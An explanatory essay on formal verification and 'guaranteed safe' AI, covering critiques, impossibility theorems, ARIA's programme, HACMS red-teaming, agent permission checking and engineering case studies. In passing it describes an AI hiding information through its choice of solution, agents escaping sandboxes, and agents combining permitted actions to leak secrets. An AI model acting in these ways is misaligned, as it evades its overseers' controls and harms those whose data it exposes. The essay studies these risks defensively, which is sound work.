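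A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. Whatever the advanced controller is doing, the verifier can check that two steps from now the car will still have enough room to stop. This is much easier to prove than that the car will never crash.

The design requires a safe state and a way to return to it. A car can usually stop, but an AI agent that has sent a confidential document to the wrong person can't get it back. Looking two steps ahead also won't help if an action does harm that nobody notices for a month. So this reply is good for physical control problems but weaker for agents that write, publish and negotiate.

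Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising failure rates of 0%. This is wrong about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which, as Ammann points out, accepts upper bounds on the probability of harm. It is a fairer description of Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier paper, in which they describe proof as the only path to guaranteed control.

### Threats that resist modelling

Dickson doubts that the method can deal with the threats people care about. He does not expect provably safe DNA synthesizers, strong guarantees that drones will never harm anyone, or proofs that chatbots will never misinform people. If the method cannot handle these comparatively simple cases, he argues, we should be even more sceptical that it can prevent a loss of control over AI.

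Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't cover chatbots, because she thinks natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also says the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. A model can allow for a million viewers switching on their kettles, but it is little help in predicting what one angry customer will do.

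Tegmark and Omohundro propose that DNA synthesizers should have to produce a proof that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this is about a thousand years of microbiology away. Dickson similarly thinks that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole human body at the level of molecules. Ammann replies that nobody needs to predict the course of an illness. She argues that one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking every protein it codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that no pair lets the virus in. Each check would involve only a tiny patch of cell membrane.

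This is a good example of how a cautious model can reduce a hopeless problem to a smaller one. But the rule's caution means it would also forbid some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. The check also falls short of proving that a piece of DNA is "safe for humans", because the rule covers only infection by a virus, and other kinds of harm would need their own rules. Ammann says that the wider defence system she builds on this check is too hard for current capabilities.

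Omohundro instead says that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the synthesizer would make only those. This is much easier to verify, because comparing a sequence with a list is ordinary programming. But their paper does mention proofs that a design is safe for humans, so Hatfield-Dodds's reading was reasonable. The board would also have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers with a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

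Each reply makes the claim easier to defend by narrowing it, and Hatfield-Dodds has complained about this pattern. He says advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when they discuss importance. Ammann's post contains some of both. She says the approach is for AI systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. A reader asked her how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

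Probably nobody would. Ammann describes guaranteed-safe AI as a way to contain such a system while still getting useful information out of it, and one could contain it by accepting only solutions to formally stated problems. That would avoid the need to model the user's mind, but it would rule out most of what people now use language models for.

Dickson's remaining objection is about timing. He agrees that AI will help to find proofs, but says that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. If only a superintelligent AI can overcome them, the help will arrive too late. Omohundro calls this the biggest challenge. Ammann expects narrow AI assistants to help with modelling too, much as in ARIA's first design. She cites as evidence of progress a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematical problems that people have already stated formally.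 AI has become much better at proving theorems since she wrote, but Dickson had already agreed that AI would help with proofs.

### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds first argues that neural networks are too large to verify usefully. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but the conclusions would then apply to a different network. Omohundro agrees that verifying the networks behind current language models is unlikely to be practical, so he wants a gatekeeper that checks each proposed action and an accompanying proof that the action is safe, regardless of how the network came up with it.

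But the gatekeeper needs a world model, so Hatfield-Dodds's main argument is that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. For the AI system that balances an electricity grid, engineers might ask what happens if it overloads a line, if an attacker feeds it false readings, or if it learns to save money by cutting off customers. They could then look for a defence against each.

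Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed-safe AI at least makes them explicit so that people can inspect them. This is true, and threat modelling relies on such assumptions too. An engineer who decides that a false reading would do no harm is relying on a model of the grid, even if it exists only in the engineer's head. But writing a formal model takes a lot of work, and a threat that nobody thought of will be missing from the model as well as from the list of threats.

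Moving a problem is worthwhile when the new problem is easier. Program verification moves the question of whether a program is correct to the question of whether its specification is correct. This is clearly worthwhile for sorting, because the specification is two lines long. It may be worthwhile for a power grid too, since the equations for power lines are simpler than a neural network. But for an agent that runs a company's correspondence, the world model would have to cover colleagues, customers and competitors, and could easily be harder to get right than the agent. So the objection that verification only moves the problem is weak for most software but strong for agents in open environments.

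Hatfield-Dodds later called it "risible" to claim that anyone can produce sound overapproximations that are also informative enough to be useful. He added that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. The second remark seems too strong. The guarantee is that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong, so it makes sense to want both. But the remark does suggest that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name when the guarantee depends on the model being right.

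Omohundro counters by repeating a claim from his paper with Tegmark, that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe. If he is right, we have a strong reason to want proofs, but that doesn't mean we can get them. In an open environment, the world model may be the weak point.

Hatfield-Dodds also criticizes a plan to build verified software tools instead of generally capable AI. He thinks such tools would perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks the plan is unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action in a loop. Omohundro agrees about the danger and again proposes gatekeepers, so that powerful AI would accept only formal problems and return only solutions with proofs. This deals with the loop as long as every important system has a gatekeeper, but it doesn't help with work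 that nobody can state as a formal problem.

Under this arrangement, an AI system could also hide information in its choice of solution. If 1,024 timetables all meet the specification, choosing one of them can convey 10 bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only one, so that the system can only give the answer or decline to give it. Where that is too strict, the specification could limit how many solutions are acceptable. People who verify ordinary programs rarely check for this, because programmers are not usually trying to send secret messages through a program's output.

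### The impossibility theorems

Several recent papers argue that verifying AI safety is mathematically impossible. They build on two results. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In the 1950s Henry Rice extended this to every question about what a program computes, apart from questions that have the same answer for all programs.

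Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide whether to run them. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
- The rules concern what a program visibly does, not how its code is written.
- The gatekeeper needs finite evidence for each verdict, which a machine can check.

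A rule might forbid a program from ever performing some operation. If the program breaks the rule, the gatekeeper can prove this by running it until it does. Watching a program that keeps the rule can't prove that it always will, because the next step might be the forbidden one. A proof may exist for a particular program, but any system of checkable evidence that covers all the safe programs also admits an unsafe one.

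The argument uses a program that runs another program and performs the forbidden operation if the other program stops. It is safe exactly when the other program runs for ever. A gatekeeper that could recognise every safe program could therefore recognise every program that runs for ever, which Turing's result rules out. Pérez-Acle also describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742.

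Two other rules are even harder to check: a program's published output must not depend on a secret, and a program must eventually answer every request. For either rule, no system of evidence can confirm every case of compliance or every case of violation.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply similar reasoning to agents. Their agent is a fixed language model that repeatedly asks a computer to run a program and reads the result. They assume that the agent can request any program, that programs may run for ever, and that a program counts as dangerous if it computes the same function as a known dangerous one. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will request a dangerous program. No guardrail can block all the dangerous programs and nothing else, and every method of certifying agents fails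 to certify some safe ones. They also report that two agents can each be safe separately but unsafe together. In Jackson's terms, each agent is part of the other's environment, so the W for each has to describe the other.

Real computers have limited time and memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. If the agent's memory holds L values, each a whole number from 0 to B, then a verifier that can only observe the agent's choices may have to examine

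(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

different situations. With ten values from 0 to 9 this is already more than ten billion. Reading the agent's code doesn't help in the worst case, because the problem is PSPACE-complete, a class for which nobody knows a fast general method and most computer scientists believe none exists. Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion for programs with a time limit. A checker that is always right must, for some programs, do about as much work as running them to the limit.

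Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, takes another route. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a long random string has high complexity. Here x records one input to an AI system, its output, and the policy that the output should follow. P(x) means that the output complies. Hasan assumes a formal theory that proves only true statements, whose proofs a computer can list, and which can express both P(x) and K(x) > n. The theorem is that once n is large enough, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form

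P(x) and K(x) > n

If the theory could prove statements of the form K(x) > n for arbitrarily large n, a small program could search through its proofs until it found such a statement, then print that x. The program would need a fixed number of bits, plus about log n more to specify n. For large n, x would therefore have a description much shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

Hasan's conclusion that a fixed verifier cannot certify all compliant cases of high complexity does not follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out proving that a case x both complies with the policy, P(x), and has complexity above n, K(x) > n. The obstacle is the complexity claim, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be unprovable for large n. The theory may still prove P(x) alone, which is all that safety requires. Suppose a policy forbids a car to exceed 50 kilometres per hour, the input is a million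 random digits of sensor noise, and the output is a speed of 30. The record is extremely complex, but a checker can confirm that it complies by looking only at the speed. Hasan also recommends that each output come with its own proof, which is close to what the proponents want.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions. It defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, and as generally intelligent only if it matches or exceeds human ability on every problem. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so again no fast method is known for the worst cases. Engineers still regularly solve large NP-complete problems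 when they verify computer chips, because the worst cases seldom come up.

### What a cautious verifier gives up

The undecidability theorems rule out a verifier that accepts every safe system and rejects every unsafe one, but they allow one that rejects every unsafe system along with some safe ones. Such verifiers are common. The Linux kernel runs an eBPF extension program only if its verifier can prove that the program is safe, and proof-carrying code works on the same principle. When people raise Turing's result, Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because we can design systems to be verifiable and refuse the rest.

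Pérez-Acle proves a theorem about when this is possible. Let P be the set of all permitted programs, O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to accept, and A the ones that it does accept. The gatekeeper does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

which means that it accepts everything it has to and nothing forbidden. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some set A between O and P is decidable. Accepting nothing is always safe, but it is no use if O contains anything. The practical question is therefore whether the programs that people need fit inside a set that a machine can check.

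Cautious rules can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible program in a very simple model of computation and applied a crude rule, which accepts a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For a similar rule about secrets, which allows no published output, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. The safe programs were rejected because the rules were crude, not because of undecidability, since exact answers are available for models this small. On another set of short programs, better methods certified 98.2% as safe and made no mistakes. For secrets, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known.

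Difficult cases were also rare among 2.2 million random programs. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the longest unsafe programs, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is less reassuring when an AI system writes a program to pass the test, since the program need not be random. A sound verifier doesn't have this weakness. A hostile author can write safe programs that the verifier rejects, but the only result is that they don't run.

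All of these theorems apply to ordinary software, and engineers built verified compilers and kernels after most of the underlying mathematics was known, so the theorems are a poor argument that AI differs from software. When a checker rejects a safe program, the programmer can usually rewrite it to make the proof easier, for example by limiting how many times a loop runs, and an AI system could do the same.

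In an open environment, a verifier may also reject a safe action because its world model allows for something that would never happen. Rewriting the program may not help, because the fault is in the world model. The engineers can learn more and tighten the model, close off part of the environment, or accept that the system will do less. The reader who asked Ammann about human psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI could do only tasks with formally verifiable solutions, a figure that none of the theorems provides.

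## The case for proving only bounded parts around the AI

Some researchers and companies accept much of this criticism but still want to use proofs. They prove properties of the software, hardware and permissions through which an AI system acts, and leave its general behaviour unproved. For example, all of an AI agent's requests to outside websites might go through a small program that allows or denies each one. Engineers could verify that program without knowing how the agent decides what to do.

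A program that checks the agent's requests is more like a sorting function than like the agent. Its input is a request with a fixed list of fields, such as the website to contact and whether to read or write, and its output is "allow" or "deny". The agent works in an open environment, but the checker is a closed program, so its specification need not mention customers or competitors.

People who hold this middle view can keep to closed domains, so they avoid Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about advocates who switch between closed domains and powerful AI. This makes their claims easier to believe but also much more modest.

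Engineers can use bounded proofs to build a barrier around an AI agent, or to protect the systems that an agent, or a person using one, might attack. ARIA has moved mainly towards protecting these systems.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's original programme had three strands: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. The machine-learning strand was meant to develop the AI capabilities the gatekeeper design needed. ARIA cancelled this strand in November 2025, shortly before applications for its next phase closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought general-purpose AI would soon acquire many of the necessary capabilities anyway. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not find a single team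 worth funding.

ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications to physical systems, though existing projects would run to completion. Those applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. According to ARIA's page on the programme that Dalrymple started, rapid advances in AI had falsified the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk dual-use AI (AI useful for both good and harm) from becoming openly available.

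A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems whose operators install it, which is a serious problem for gatekeepers in general. If attackers can get a capable model without a gatekeeper, a provably safe controller for the electricity grid does nothing to stop them. A firewall without exploitable bugs still helps against attackers, regardless of the tools they use.

Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as programme director and published a new version of his thesis in May 2026. It moves £18 million of the programme's £59 million budget from machine learning to tools. Ammann thinks international consensus on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI instead. It will start with cybersecurity, where she thinks the need is urgent and the prospects are unusually good.

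Dalrymple's leading idea in the interview was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires, and AI is making sophisticated attacks available to more people. He also preferred information technology because engineers can quickly find out whether something works. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals offered to fund teams that would build and verify security-critical components, and teams that would attack them.

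In her thesis, Ammann still envisages a wider scope, moving from ordinary software to code verified together with a model of the chip it runs on, and then to energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices. Some of these systems might combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup, as in ARIA's first design. Others would only give advice, with a guarantee relative to a formal model. For subjects such as epidemics and the climate, where scientists are unsure what causes what, she suggests the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

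ARIA has therefore changed the order of its work more than its goal. Ammann says it is an open question how fast the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields. She also says that AI's usefulness for the work depends on how aligned and reliable it is, even though a checker removes the need to trust it blindly. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and she expects other people to develop the most important applications after that.

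The change extends beyond ARIA. In *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), the editor of a newsletter on guaranteed-safe AI wrote that the newsletter would now be more explicitly about AI security.

### Vehicles with verified parts

Dalrymple and Ammann cite HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to argue that verified software can resist attackers. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, ran the programme from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, is now ARIA's chief executive.

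*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the program's engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A "red team" of professional hackers then tried to break in. They knew the whole design and had all the source code, but could not touch the vehicles. The engineers also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

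The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly it themselves.

In the first phase, the engineers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a restricted programming language that made proofs easier. They proved three properties of the whole system:

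- The software is memory-safe, which rules out a large class of attacks that read or overwrite parts of memory they should not reach.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authenticated sender.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motors.

Each property concerns the quadcopter's software and the messages it receives. The last one is carefully worded because a jammer can still stop messages from arriving, which no onboard program could prevent. The red team had another six weeks with the new quadcopter and failed to hack into it.

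The second phase is more relevant to AI. Real vehicles contain a lot of software that nobody will verify, so the engineers deliberately included some. They put a camera application running on Linux on one side of a partition and the verified code for communicating with the ground on the other. A verified kernel, seL4, whose proof took years of work, kept the two apart. This time the red team also started with administrator access to the Linux side, so they could run any code there.

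After six weeks, the attackers had not escaped the partition or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test they launched an attack from inside the quadcopter while it was flying, which destroyed the camera application but affected nothing critical to the flight. The engineers had proved nothing about the code on the Linux side and did not need to predict what it would do. An AI agent in a sandbox is in much the same position as that code. But the partition did not protect the camera application, so a vehicle that needed its camera to avoid trees would still have been at risk.

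Fisher and colleagues conclude from this that it is enough to verify the parts of the code on which security depends and use them to contain the rest, and that engineers should not try to verify everything. In the third phase, the engineers added a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep an aircraft inside a permitted area. In a demonstration, malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic and malware that came with a camera both failed to make the helicopter leave that area.

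Fisher and her co-authors were judging their own programme. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, is more mixed. It credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but lists weaknesses that remained at the end. The red team could make an aircraft violate its geofence. It could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the engineers had badly modelled the vehicle's ability to slow down. Some communication channels were still vulnerable because DARPA had put much of communications security outside the programme's scope. The red team also found that non-experts could misuse the verification tools and believe they had stronger guarantees than they did.

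Draper Laboratory classes the geofence and the crashes as weaknesses in specifications. The vehicle that crashed resembles Jackson's lift with worn brakes, because its software relied on a false assumption about stopping. So even in a programme designed around bounded proofs, the environment mattered once a property concerned where a vehicle would be rather than which messages it would accept.

HACMS is still good evidence that a verified boundary can hold against skilled people who know exactly how it works. It is weaker evidence about attackers who can run thousands of AI agents for months, because the red team had only a few six-week periods to try to break in. The proofs don't depend on how long anyone tries, but they assume things about the hardware that a more persistent attacker might find a way to violate.

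### Checking a change of permissions

The boundary around an AI agent is partly a list of permissions, and the list changes as the agent works. In September 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA introduced a platform for containing agents. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that the platform's main software component, OpenShell, runs each agent in an isolated environment and enforces rules about files, networks and other resources. NVIDIA says a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests and can, for instance, let the agent read from an online service but not write to it.

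If the supervisor blocks a request, the agent can propose a new rule and wait for a decision. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* recommends limiting each proposal to one kind of request and the smallest safe part of a website. During a long task, an agent might make dozens of harmless-looking proposals, and a tired reviewer could easily approve one that allows more than it appears to.

Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, an account from NVIDIA's OpenShell researchers, therefore turns to mathematical proof. The precedent is Amazon Web Services, which has used proofs to check who can get access to its cloud services. The proofs come from an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are facts about things like numbers and text.)

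Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), a post about a similar tool, has an example that is easy to adapt to an agent's permissions. Suppose that an agent may read from and write to its own project's files but must not touch anyone else's. The old policy allows a request if

(own and read) or (own and write)

An AI system tidies this up and proposes

own and read or write

The new version looks like a harmless abbreviation. To find out whether it allows any request that the old one forbade, the solver looks for a request that satisfies

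new and not old

The solver treats "own", "read" and "write" as variables that can each be true or false, and looks for a combination that makes the whole formula true. By convention "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the new policy means "(own and read) or write". Suppose the solver tries own = false, read = true and write = true. The new policy allows this because "write" is true, and the old one forbids it because both of its halves require "own", so this combination satisfies the formula.

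But "read" and "write" are two values of the same field, and a single request can't have both. The solver's theory of the field rules out that combination, so the solver tries own = false, read = false and write = true. This combination is possible, so the answer is yes, and the solver returns a request to write to someone else's files as a counterexample. In Google's original, the policy concerns network ports, and the missing brackets open port 443 to systems where it should be closed.

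The corrected policy is

own and (read or write)

Now the solver finds nothing, because any request that the new policy allows must be to read or write the agent's own files, and the old policy allows all of those. When a solver reports that a formula can't be satisfied, it has covered every possible request. A person could check the eight combinations of three letters by hand, but a real policy also refers to web addresses and port numbers, which have far too many values for that.

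Google's tool applies a stricter test by checking whether the two policies are equivalent. A proposal that removed the agent's write permission would fail that test but pass the one above. Equivalence is the right test when someone has only tidied up a policy, but when permissions change, engineers usually care only about whether the agent gains any.

An agent's request for a new permission will always fail a comparison with its current policy, because that policy forbids the requested action. The operator can instead write a maximum policy in advance, and the solver can check whether each proposal stays within it. NVIDIA's policy prover compares permissions with boundaries of this kind. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that in NVIDIA's own test, an AI reviewer wrongly approved one proposal in 416 decisions, and OpenShell rejected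 the resulting policy before it took effect.

Comparing policies also can't reveal a mistake that was already in the old one. To catch such mistakes, Google lets engineers state a rule that any policy must obey. In one example, a policy decides which jobs may run on a company's live systems, and the engineers require it to refuse every request that is neither approved nor made by an administrator. The solver finds that the policy allows jobs with special privileges without checking for either. Someone still had to think of the rule, but it is short and much easier to read than the policy.

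The answers have limits even inside the formal model. If a possible fault depends on a function that Google's tool can't translate into logic, the tool reports "Inconclusive". Engineers can also save time by limiting how deeply it searches through nested data, but then it can't rule out faults below that depth.

### Harm through permitted actions

A proof about permissions covers the form of a request but not its meaning. The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's platform does not by itself prevent an AI model from making mistakes or behaving deceptively. In the newspaper's example, an agent is allowed to open a folder to retrieve an invoice, and OpenShell stops it from changing files it has no authority to change. But if the agent were also allowed to email the accounts department, it could send the wrong bank details under the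 same permission it uses to send the right ones.

Engineers can sometimes replace part of a judgement about meaning with a check on form. They could allow payments only to accounts on an approved list and only up to £500, which a machine can check by comparing two fields. This resembles Omohundro's list of approved DNA sequences. It works when the harm shows up in something a machine can compare. No list of fields separates a helpful email from a misleading one. A specification that did so would have to describe what the reader believes and what is true, so the engineers would need a world model again.

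Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. If an agent may read confidential files and may post on a public website, a policy that judges each request separately will allow it to read a secret and then publish it. The operator could refuse to give any agent both permissions, or track what each agent has read. Both are feasible but make the agent less useful or the policy more complicated. Pérez-Acle found secrecy much harder to certify than a ban on a single operation, which suggests that the complications could be considerable.

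Finally, the boundary is also an assumption about the environment. NVIDIA (2026) says that every outgoing network connection passes through its proxy, the program that enforces the policy, and that an agent cannot bypass it. In Jackson's terms, this claim belongs to W. The solver's proof concerns S, because it shows which requests the policy allows. The requirement that the agent never writes to other people's files follows only if every request is actually checked against the policy. A bug in the sandbox, or an approved website that forwards messages to other sites on request, would break the assumption without affecting the proof.

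Such assumptions do fail. The evaluation organization METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before. According to Help Net Security, NVIDIA says reports of agents escaping test environments helped drive the development of its platform. The platform's design includes a watchdog called Sentry, which runs on separate hardware and can stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. This protects against some sandbox failures, but it relies on Sentry detecting everything the agent does.

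HACMS went further and proved part of the assumption. The proof of seL4 covered the isolation of the Linux partition, so the engineers relied mainly on the hardware and on having set up the kernel correctly. This is possible because people design the boundary and can rebuild it to make it easier to verify, which they can't do with the person who reads the agent's email.

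## Whether a model of the environment can be specified

Critics such as Dickson doubt that anyone can write adequate environment assumptions, W, for an agent in an open environment. Engineers already write such assumptions for aircraft and cars, and we can work out in detail what happens when one of them is false.

### The Warsaw landing accident

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. An A320 slows on the runway using wheel brakes, spoilers and reversers. Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust in flight is catastrophic, so the software allows it only once the aircraft is on the ground.

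The software can't observe directly whether the aircraft is on the ground, so it relies on signals from the two main landing gears. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers extend, if the pilots have selected them, when at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Load:** each main landing gear bears at least 6.3 tonnes, enough to compress its shock absorber.
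- **Wheel speed:** the wheels on both main landing gears turn at a rate that corresponds to more than 72 knots.

The reversers depend on the load condition alone, and the pilots can't override either rule. For the spoilers, Jackson's three kinds of statement look like this:

- R: the spoilers can extend exactly when the aircraft is on the ground.
- S: the spoilers can extend exactly when the load condition or the wheel-speed condition holds.
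- W: the aircraft is on the ground exactly when the load condition or the wheel-speed condition holds.

S can't repeat R, because the software receives signals from the landing gear but can't directly detect whether the aircraft has landed. W has to connect those signals to the landing.

At Warsaw, W was false for nine seconds. Another crew had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots aimed for about 20 knots above the normal approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They expected a crosswind and tilted the aircraft into it, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left landing gear registered contact nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers started only then, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds after that. The aircraft was still travelling at 72 knots when it left the runway.

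Leyman (1996), an aeronautical engineer with past connections to Airbus, works out why both conditions failed in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. When the nose wheel came down, the aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still carried 49.5 of its roughly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 the load condition requires. The load condition would have failed even with the wings level, although Leyman estimates that the delay would then have been about four seconds. The wheel-speed condition failed because the worn, lightly loaded tyres slid over about 3 millimetres of water on the runway instead of turning.

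How well two alternative conditions protect against the failure of either one depends on whether their failures are independent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the usual calculation: if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, then both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two failure rates of one in a thousand would combine to give one in a million. At Warsaw the failures were not independent. The excess speed kept weight off the landing gear, and the lack of weight helped the tyres to slide. A model that treated the conditions as independent would have greatly underestimated the risk.

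A textbook extract, O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, states that the inquiry showed the braking software had operated according to its specification. The Main Commission said this less directly, finding the aircraft serviceable and describing the braking systems responding as their logic required. It named the pilots' decisions as the cause of the accident, with the design of the braking systems and gaps in the manual as contributing factors. Leyman thinks it pointless to look for a single cause. He calculates that the aircraft would have stopped on the runway if the software had accepted one main landing gear and the nose wheel as proof of landing, as on the A330 and A340. It would also have stopped if the tyres had gripped, or if the pilots had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual and landed with the wings level.

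Some of W was in that manual and not in the software. According to Leyman, the braking logic works at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's own manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 8. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, leaving a margin of 3, in winds that might reach 30 knots. The aircraft was 29 knots too fast as it descended through 50 feet. An airline could therefore make the software's assumption less reliable by editing a manual, without changing any code, and a proof about the code would have remained valid.

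The specification itself is also surprisingly hard to establish. Leyman and the Main Commission describe the trigger for the spoilers slightly differently. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, translated the flight manual's account of the braking systems into a formal notation and found the account ambiguous and incomplete. Even the words "on the ground" are unclear when an aircraft has one main landing gear on the runway but is still mostly held up by its wings. Jackson would require a designation to settle what the words mean.

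The Main Commission recommended that Airbus look into letting pilots override the logic in an emergency. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus had since added logic that reduces lift as soon as the aircraft touches down. This puts weight on the wheels sooner, which makes W true more often instead of replacing it with a better W. Engineers can do this when they control part of the environment.

Software engineers still use the accident in teaching, for example in the University of Michigan's lecture slides *Requirements* (2023). In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson thinks that most failures of critical computer-based systems probably have causes other than a program failing to meet its formal specification. If he is right, proving that programs meet their specifications won't prevent most of these failures, even in fields where people understand the physics well.

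### A following-distance rule for cars

The braking logic at Warsaw relied on an assumption that nobody had written next to it. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for how self-driving cars keep a safe distance and give way, the assumptions are part of the formulas. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, proposed the rules in 2017. The rules assume limits on how other cars can move, and the self-driving car must be ready for anything within those limits, so it doesn't have to predict what other drivers will do.

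The rule for following another car sets a minimum distance d:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The terms are:

- v, the speed of the following car, and u, the speed of the car in front
- ρ (rho), the time the following car takes to respond
- a, the most that the following car might accelerate during that time
- b, the braking that the following car can guarantee
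- B, the hardest that the car in front might brake

The formula comes from imagining the worst case. Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour, and the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. With ρ = 1 second, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², this is what follows:

1. The following car takes a second to respond and may be accelerating during that time. It covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres and reaches 23 metres per second.
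2. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 23²/8 = 66.1 metres to stop.
3. Meanwhile the car in front stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres.

The following car therefore needs a gap of 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres, or about 63. It always moves at least as fast as the car in front, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The proof then only has to compare where they stop. If the car in front brakes more gently, or the following car brakes harder, the final gap is larger.

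Suppose rain halves the following car's braking from 4 m/s² to 2. Step 2 then takes 132.3 metres instead of 66.1, and the minimum distance rises to about 129 metres. The formula and its proof do not change, but if the software still has b set to 4, the car will leave a gap of 63 metres, and in the worst case it will hit the stationary car in front at nearly 60 kilometres per hour.

The table shows how the distance depends on what one assumes, with both cars travelling at 20 metres per second.

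| Assumption about braking | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Following car 4 m/s², car in front 8 m/s² | 63 m |
| Following car 2 m/s², car in front 8 m/s² | 129 m |
| Following car 2 m/s², car in front 4 m/s² | 104 m |
| Following car 4 m/s², car in front stops dead | 88 m |

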